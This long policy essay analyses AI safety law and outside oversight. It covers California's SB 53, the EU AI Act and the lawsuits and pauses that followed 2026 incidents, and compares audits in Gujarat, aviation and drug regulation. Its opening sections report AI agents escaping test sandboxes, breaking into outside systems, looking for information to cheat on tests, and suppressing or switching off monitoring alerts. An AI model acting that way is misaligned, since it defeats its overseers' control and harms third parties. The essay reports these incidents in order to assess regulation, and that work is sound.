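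Developers could provide better evidence by publishing their figures on testing staff, testing time and delayed launches from before and after SB 53. These figures would not help attackers. So far, the most expensive safety decisions visible to outsiders are the training pauses of 2026, which followed break-ins by the developers' own AI agents.

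## What the 2026 break-ins by AI agents showed about the laws

The break-ins that led to those pauses became public in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, had broken into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack and had made them less likely to refuse such work, according to the company statement in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no contact with the outside world. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the agents got out and looked for information that would help them cheat on the test.

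California later sued over the attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents working together for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

More cases soon came out. Anthropic said the same month that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI's models had also got into non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The press did not cover this until late September. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies often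 disclosed these events weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there were. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit against five developers, refers to thousands of events under investigation. Its examples include an attempt to hack a university library and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Counting all such events will give a much higher number than counting only break-ins.

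Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the agents "rogue". OpenAI had told them to get the best score they could and given them the means to hack, so she blamed a badly designed task and a weak sandbox. Her objection matters legally because a company is easier to hold responsible for a badly run test than for a machine whose behavior nobody could have predicted.

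### Was OpenAI obliged to report the attack?

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. But three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported any of these at Hugging Face.

The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents clearly got past OpenAI's controls, but they didn't necessarily use deception to do it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit alleges OpenAI's models have tried to deceive the systems that monitor them. If the agents did this during the attack, they met that part of the definition.

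SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce it. That exclusion probably doesn't help OpenAI, because the company designed its test to measure hacking, not escape from the company's own sandbox. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that cheating on a test is very different from killing 50 people. The state could reply that agents able to break into Hugging Face might also break into a hospital.

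A report was therefore arguably, but not clearly, required. If it was, SB 53's 15-day deadline was 5 August at the latest, counting from OpenAI's announcement.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed an incident report. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. A summary with no incidents would mean that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had filed a report.

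Pho (2026) argues more firmly in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law, including by requiring developers to watch for such break-ins during training and testing.

OpenAI may have had a clearer duty to report in October. According to the Associated Press, the company disclosed early that month that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If an agent did this in ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and hiding an alert closely resembles deception. The state would still have to show an increase in catastrophic risk.

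*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including for loss of control. This was the easiest alleged SB 53 breach to check that summer, because an outsider could compare OpenAI's promises with its website, whereas applying the law to the break-in requires logs that only OpenAI has.

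### Does the EU law cover a model before release?

On 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It sent its first requests for information in late August, although accounts differ on the exact date and the number of requests. Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October.

A request for information is the mildest of the Commission's powers, but under the Act, an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request can bring the same maximum fine as a breach of the safety duties.

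The Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, treats a cyberattack involving a model as a possible serious incident even if nobody gets hurt. It therefore seems to fit the Hugging Face attack much better than SB 53 does.

But the AI Act may not have applied to all the models involved. It exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only the more capable model as unreleased, so the Commission has a better claim over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could still argue that it was testing a version of Sol with fewer refusals, which its customers never had.

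Three arguments favour a wider reading. A company's duty to notify the Commission about a very large model can begin months before release. Under the Act's introductory text, developers should also manage severe risks throughout a model's life, which begins, under the Commission's guidelines, at the start of the main training run. Finally, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the break-in at Hugging Face involved real servers.

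The last argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial to collect data outside a laboratory, and OpenAI didn't mean its agents to leave the sandbox. The guidelines also aren't binding, so a court could instead follow the plain words of the exemption. The dispute matters beyond this case because developers often remove safeguards to test what an unreleased model can do. If the exemption is broad, the EU duties are weakest during such tests, when a model may be most dangerous.

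California's SB 53 applies to a developer from the start of training but leaves out most cyberattacks that injure nobody. The EU rules cover such attacks but may not cover the models that carried out this one.

### California sues under two older laws

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the attack. His office served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Reuters calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

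The complaint's title page lists two laws, and SB 53 is not one of them. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is a public nuisance law from the civil code California adopted in 1872, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people.

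The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. But the lawsuit doesn't depend on such a breach. If Bonta had sued only for an SB 53 penalty, he would have had to prove one of the few breaches that the law punishes.

The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to test more safely, return money it gained unfairly, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the lawsuit would force OpenAI to put monitoring and secure testing environments in place. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its safeguards but doesn't set a standard for monitoring or testing environments.

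The financial penalty may be small or enormous, depending on how a judge counts. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If each of the 80 losses of control counted once against both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation. A million misled customers would bring the figure to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

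California had a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI. AI investment has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and about half of that investment is linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The American agency that approved BP's oil spill plan had a similar conflict of interest. Bonta's lawsuit suggests that his office is more independent than that agency was, though he sued only after the harm had occurred.

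### Was the attack foreseeable?

OpenAI called the attack unprecedented, while the state calls it "entirely foreseeable". Both could be right, since an event can be easy to predict even if it has never happened before. The complaint says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The second allegation matters more, because a general warning about AI doesn't prove that OpenAI knew this sandbox was failing.

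OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office.

The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, given Anthropic's three break-ins. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress from organisations such as METR that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI's methods may therefore have been fairly normal. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining both companies, so a case against Anthropic could still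 follow.

But the state claims that OpenAI misled people, and other companies' failures don't rebut that claim. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with close monitoring, while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a judge agrees, the company's safety statements will have become evidence against it, much as Mississippi Power & Light's hiring policy did. Other developers might then test more carefully or make fewer promises about safety.

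The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. According to the California Attorney General, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says it still doesn't know about every incident. A judge can settle this dispute more easily than most of the case by comparing the state's questions with the documents OpenAI handed over.

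It also shows how little the state learned through SB 53. A safety regulator would want near-miss data like the record of 80 losses of control every month. The attorney general's office got the number from OpenAI after opening an investigation, and was still asking for the details when it sued.

No court has ruled on either claim.

### The other investigations

Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A separate group of eight states had already sued the company over harm to ChatGPT users, not the break-ins.

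The private lawsuit that Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups prepared that November is broader than California's. The groups want a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok. Like California, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law, partly because private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property.

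The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. According to Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack can't have prompted the inquiry, although it has probably given the FTC more to investigate.

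The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so its inquiry is closer to California's case than to enforcement of a frontier AI law. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

### Why the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic made their most expensive safety decisions while these investigations were only beginning. The order of events helps show what caused them.

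| Date in 2026 | What the companies did | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announced the attack | |
| 2 August | | The EU's enforcement powers began |
| 7 August | OpenAI paused some internal work on its next model, Astra | |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training | |
| August | | California announced a formal investigation |
| Late August | | The Commission sent its first requests |
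| 31 August | Anthropic reported its own pauses | |
| 3 September | OpenAI began to release Astra | |
| 16 September | OpenAI published rules for disclosing incidents | |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models | |
| 28 September | The press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | | California served its subpoena |
| 30 September | | An official confirmed the FTC inquiry |
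| October | | The Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | | California sued OpenAI |

The August pauses look mainly like a response to the break-ins. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it stopped some of the training that prepares models for release and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Both companies had just found their agents inside other organisations' computers, and no authority had ordered either to stop.

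SB 53 may have played some part in OpenAI's decision on 7 August to pause Astra work that didn't meet its new controls. That day the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for safeguards at that level even during development. OpenAI made that commitment before SB 53 passed and might have kept it anyway, but breaking it could now bring a fine.

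Press reports attribute OpenAI's September training pause to the behaviour of its agents, but they differ on which incident led to it. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the Press Trust of India links the pause to an agent that got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead points to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it didn't give any outsider the power to check them.

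OpenAI's shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, is probably the best evidence of a safety decision that cost a developer money. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do. The failed test and the planned date make this more convincing than an unexplained delay, though the public can't see the test results or what OpenAI changed afterwards.

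By then California was investigating, and OpenAI's lawyers surely knew that another break-in by a new model would look terrible in court. An anticipation effect is therefore quite plausible for September, but less so for early August. It also explains OpenAI's disclosure rules of 16 September better than it explains the pauses. The company promised to report incidents "even when significance is uncertain", which answered a criticism state officials were making at the time.

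Reputation probably mattered too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and told investors in November that an AI catastrophe might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. Businesses that let AI agents into their systems also had reason to worry. Still, OpenAI began releasing Astra only six weeks after announcing the Hugging Face attack, so neither public alarm nor official attention kept its most capable model off the market for long.

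On 4 September the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of AI development, with outside verification. They said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that the pact should not replace legislation. They had to ask because none of the three laws lets a state order a developer to pause.

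## Checking by outsiders: audits, inspections and incident reports

California learned of OpenAI's 80 losses of control only through an investigation, and SB 53 gives the state no routine way to check what a company tells it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

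A law can instead require a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a company's compliance or safety. It can also provide for government inspections or for reports of things that went wrong. In each case, it matters who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker may see and what happens after a bad finding. The best evidence on the effects of who chooses and who pays comes from factories in western India.

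### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules were otherwise strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for a false report.

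*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to new rules for 2009 and 2010:

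1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

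The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers repeated some measurements at those plants too, so the researchers could check how accurate the audits were in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, presumably because making up a reading just under the limit was cheaper than taking a real one.

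Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 28.8% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23.4 percentage points, a reduction of

23.4 / 28.8 = 81%.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported higher pollution readings at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

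The plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far over the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

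The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, higher pay achieves little without repeat measurements, because an auditor can accept it and still take a bribe. And an auditor who hopes the plant will hire them again has a reason to be lenient even if somebody might check the figures.

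The reform did nothing about plants that avoided the audit. About 30% of plants in each group filed no report. Some claimed the rule didn't apply to them, as New York employers do under Local Law 144.

### More inspections, little more compliance

The same team also tested whether more government inspections would help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for a random group of Gujarat plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, even though these plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, according to Duflo and colleagues' 2014 draft.

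Inspectors normally chose their own targets. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to pollute most might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as random ones. Random visits mostly found moderate violations, which rarely led to a serious penalty.

California's random workplace inspections reduced injuries. But the Gujarat result suggests that doubling the number of inspectors may do little if the companies they catch face no consequences.

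The researchers also found that Gujarat's regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, so better monitoring would have cut emissions further. An AI regulator could inspect every frontier developer, but would still have to choose which releases and records to examine closely. It could send most of its staff where it expects problems and make a few random checks to find out what it was missing.

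### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

American aircraft regulation, by contrast, let the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading activated software called MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner design, but American law lets it appoint a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this for the 737 MAX, and the FAA supervised them. They handled most of the plane's certification plans. An international panel concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, to assess it independently.

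During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about this change. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled those officials. However, a jury acquitted the only one of the two to stand trial.

A congressional committee reported that in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents who did this checking said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they complained.

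The case for delegation is serious. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became very safe, and its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that it would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. Congressional investigators also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, so direct control would not have solved everything. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who does this work, and banned the manufacturers' managers from interfering with it.

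Boeing's checkers had excellent access but worked for Boeing. Outside AI evaluators are more independent but often have too little access. For example, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that METR said it had only "limited access" in a 2024 evaluation.

### California licenses a profession it doesn't require

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. However, developers don't have to hire an auditor, so they can still assess their own work.

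Her law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to a legislative digest published by CalMatters, auditors may not audit a company in which they have a financial interest, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Registered auditors can't punish their own staff for whistleblowing. Those who break the rules can lose their place on the register, and the state can refer them to the attorney general. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, presents the register as preparation in case a later law makes audits compulsory.

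The other law creates approved auditors, called independent verification organisations, to assess the risks of AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also write a procedure for removing an organisation that misleads it or lets its own cybersecurity lapse.

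Under SB 813, a company can pay for its own assessment at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That condition rules out open bribes. But auditors in Gujarat knew, without it being written into a contract, that a harsh report might lose them a client, and the same will be true in California.

A developer might hire an approved organisation anyway, because SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues over harm. This incentive is sensible if judges read the audit critically, but Edelman's research on employment cases gives some reason to doubt that they will.

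Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but developers appear to be free to choose their own auditor. Because the auditor only has to check procedures, Larkfield could commit to an easy test in its framework and pass the audit by running it.

California may yet change who chooses the auditors. On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to speed up both laws and asked four experts for further proposals. Their November report recommended mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The report also suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assignment by the state, which legislators have not passed, would bring an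 American AI law closer to the Gujarat system than any has come so far.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU already requires audits in another part of the technology industry. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met duties such as assessing and limiting the risks its service creates.

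The platform chooses the auditor, but the law restricts the choice. An audit firm can't sell the platform other services on the same subjects for a year before or after the audit, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat had a stricter limit of three years, but it didn't prevent false reports. In Europe, well-known accounting firms do much of the work, so they also have reputations to protect, but they have large corporate clients to keep.

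The Act is stronger on access and follow-up. Platforms must give auditors the data they need and access to their offices. If the auditor reports a problem, the platform has a month to adopt a plan explaining how it will fix the problem or why it won't. It must also publish the audit and the plan. The European Commission can run its own investigation and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, so an auditor who overlooks a violation risks embarrassment if the Commission later finds it.

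The first reports came out in late 2024 and, unlike most Gujarat audits before the reform, included negative findings. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, where the public most needed one. Nobody has tested these audits with an experiment like the one in Gujarat, so nobody knows how many violations the auditors miss.

### Evaluators inside the developers

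On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

An embedded evaluator could see things that an auditor who visits once a year would miss, including internal use, for which California has only companies' own summaries. Someone working in the building could watch the tests, ask engineers what went wrong and notice if a launch date moved.

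For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and moved them on after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The companies cover most of the commission's budget through fees, but they can't choose the inspector. Residents can still miss things, as they did at Davis-Besse while acid corroded the reactor's lid.

As of December 2026, neither developer appears to have published a report by an embedded evaluator, or the terms that would show how independent the evaluators are, especially whether they can choose what to examine, publish without permission and keep their access after a hostile report. In his September order, Newsom asked the experts to consider making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Until a law requires embedded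 evaluators, a developer can end the arrangement at any time.

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. METR is a nonprofit, so the pressure isn't only about fees. Evaluators also can't do their job if they lose access to the developers' best models.

| Scheme | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Does anyone repeat the work? | What may the checker see? | What follows a bad finding? |
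|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Yes, 20% at random | The plant and its emissions | Fines, closure or loss of utilities |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Not routinely | Whatever the developer agrees to | Nothing automatic |
| Illinois' yearly audits | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer | Not routinely | Evidence of whether it followed procedures | A possible fine if it broke the law |
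| EU platform audits | The platform | The platform | The Commission can investigate | Relevant data and premises | A public plan, and possible fines |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | No public terms | No public plan to | Potentially internal tests and models | Nothing the law requires |

All of the AI schemes leave the company to choose who checks it. A state could fix this at little cost by collecting a fee from every frontier developer and assigning the auditors itself.

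Repeat checks would need a different design from Gujarat's, because each AI auditor will have few clients. If a regulator repeats a random 20% of audits, an auditor who files four false reports in a year has a

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

chance of having at least one repeated. An AI auditor who files a single false report has only a 20% chance. With five to ten frontier developers in the country, though, a regulator could repeat part of every audit.

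### How pilots report their own mistakes

Audits show what a company was like when the auditor looked. A regulator also needs to hear about what goes wrong between audits, and aviation has the best-known way of getting people to report it.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

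The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, which can't punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of what happened. NASA removes anything that could identify the sender and returns a dated slip as proof of filing.

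If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who can use the slip to prove they reported it to NASA within ten days will normally avoid a fine or suspension. The mistake must have been accidental, and the pilot must not have had another violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

NASA has received more than two million reports. Its analysts can warn airlines and airports about a badly drawn chart or a confusing taxiway, often before anyone gets hurt. Researchers can also search the anonymous reports.

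The reports can't show how often anything happens. Filing is voluntary, so a rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that more people know about the scheme. Pilots also have more reason to report mistakes they think the FAA may have noticed. NASA warns against treating the counts as accident rates. The counts would be poor evidence of whether a safety law had worked, though a single good report can be enough to get a hazard fixed.

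### California's channel for AI incidents

SB 53 requires companies, but not individuals, to report incidents. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) must also accept reports from the public. According to Counsel Stack's extract of the law, officials can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies after considering the risks to security and trade secrets.

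Filing an incident report doesn't protect a company from penalties, so its lawyers have a reason to decide that a borderline event falls outside the law's narrow definition. Blanket immunity would be a mistake, because a developer could hurt people and escape penalties by reporting it. Aviation's compromise would suit AI better. California could protect companies that promptly report accidental near misses, but keep the penalties for concealment and actual harm.

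Starting in January 2027, OES has to publish a yearly anonymised summary of incidents. There are so few frontier developers that even a short description of an incident could reveal the company, whereas pilots are easy to keep anonymous because thousands of them file reports each month. A summary vague enough to hide the company may not help anyone prevent the next incident. Confidential warnings to other developers would be more useful, and OES could send them without waiting for the yearly summary.

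The experts' November report recommended that California widen its definition of a reportable incident and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. In his order, Newsom had specifically asked about loss-of-control incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. A wider definition would produce many more reports, most of them about minor incidents, and 48 hours is often too short to find out what happened. Requiring a brief notice first and a full report later would allow more time to investigate.

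OES would also need to sort the reports. Ziosi and her co-authors count this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, and they advise the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. OES could sensibly sort reports first by what harm can still be prevented, and then by the damage so far. It could read reports of continuing danger the same day, then look for weaknesses that other developers might share, and store the rest in fixed categories so that patterns show up later. A report of an agent that switched off its own monitoring would then get attention quickly, even if the agent did nothing harmful afterwards.

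Developers won't always know about an incident first. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack from Hugging Face. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent reporting that reaches beyond the frontier companies. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available AI models, running on local computers, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals released one, no frontier developer would necessarily see it or have a duty to report it.

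### Too few auditors, no agreed test and the danger of access

Stricter rules on conflicts of interest will at first shrink the already small supply of people who can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. But much of an audit doesn't require that expertise. An ordinary security or accounting firm can check whether Larkfield ran a test on the date it claims, who approved the launch and how many employees can copy the weights. The state could save the specialists for testing dangerous abilities.

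The lack of an agreed test is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework because there are no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control or a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. Under the proposal, a federal centre would develop these methods later with the companies it evaluates. The institute adds that officials still haven't settled which cyber incidents companies must report under a 2022 law. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit and standard instruments, so a second engineer could show that the first reading was false. Without an agreed test, two honest AI evaluators may disagree because one spent longer trying to get the model to misbehave.

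The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace is a good reason not to write one test into law for ten years, but a weaker reason to put off audits, since an auditor can already check facts and repeat the company's own tests. On questions of judgement, the auditor should publish the method and any doubts, because a simple pass could give false reassurance, as the Nimrod safety case did.

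Giving outsiders access also creates risks. A thief could break in using an outsider's login, and detailed results from a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon. Testing can also go wrong, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Developers can limit these risks by having vetted evaluators work on the company's own computers, with no way to copy the weights. Many checks don't require the weights. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would protect outside researchers from legal action for testing public models. A law could also list the minimum that every auditor must see, including test logs, records of launch decisions and the version of the model that customers will get. Without such a list, a developer could cite security as a reason to withhold embarrassing information.

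## Permission, penalties and liability

A developer may still launch a model despite an auditor's worst findings if the launch is legal and waiting would cost more. Legislators can remove that choice by requiring permission before launch, or make it expensive through fines and lawsuits. American drug companies have needed some form of permission for new medicines since 1938, so medicine is a good place to see the benefits and drawbacks of requiring it.

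### The drug law of 1962

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died after taking it. Congress then required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. But they didn't have to show that it worked, and they could normally start selling it if the agency didn't object within 60 days.

The sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, led Congress to tighten the drug law. Very few of the children were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept finding the manufacturer's data inadequate and never let the 60 days run out. The main new requirement in the amendments of October 1962 was that a manufacturer supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that its drug worked, although effectiveness hadn't been the problem with thalidomide. The FDA also had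 to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, whereas previously a drug could be sold if the agency didn't object in time.

The amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone since 1938. Outside scientists reviewed the evidence on whether these drugs worked. By 1984, the FDA had ruled on 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them (about 30%) ineffective. Most of these left the market.

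The economist Sam Peltzman thought the amendments had harmed patients more than they helped. In a 1973 study, he used data from the years before the amendments to estimate that about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared without them. Companies actually introduced about 16, or 60% fewer. He also found little sign that the new drugs worked better than the old ones. Overall, he compared the amendments to a tax of 5 to 10% on what Americans spent on medicines.

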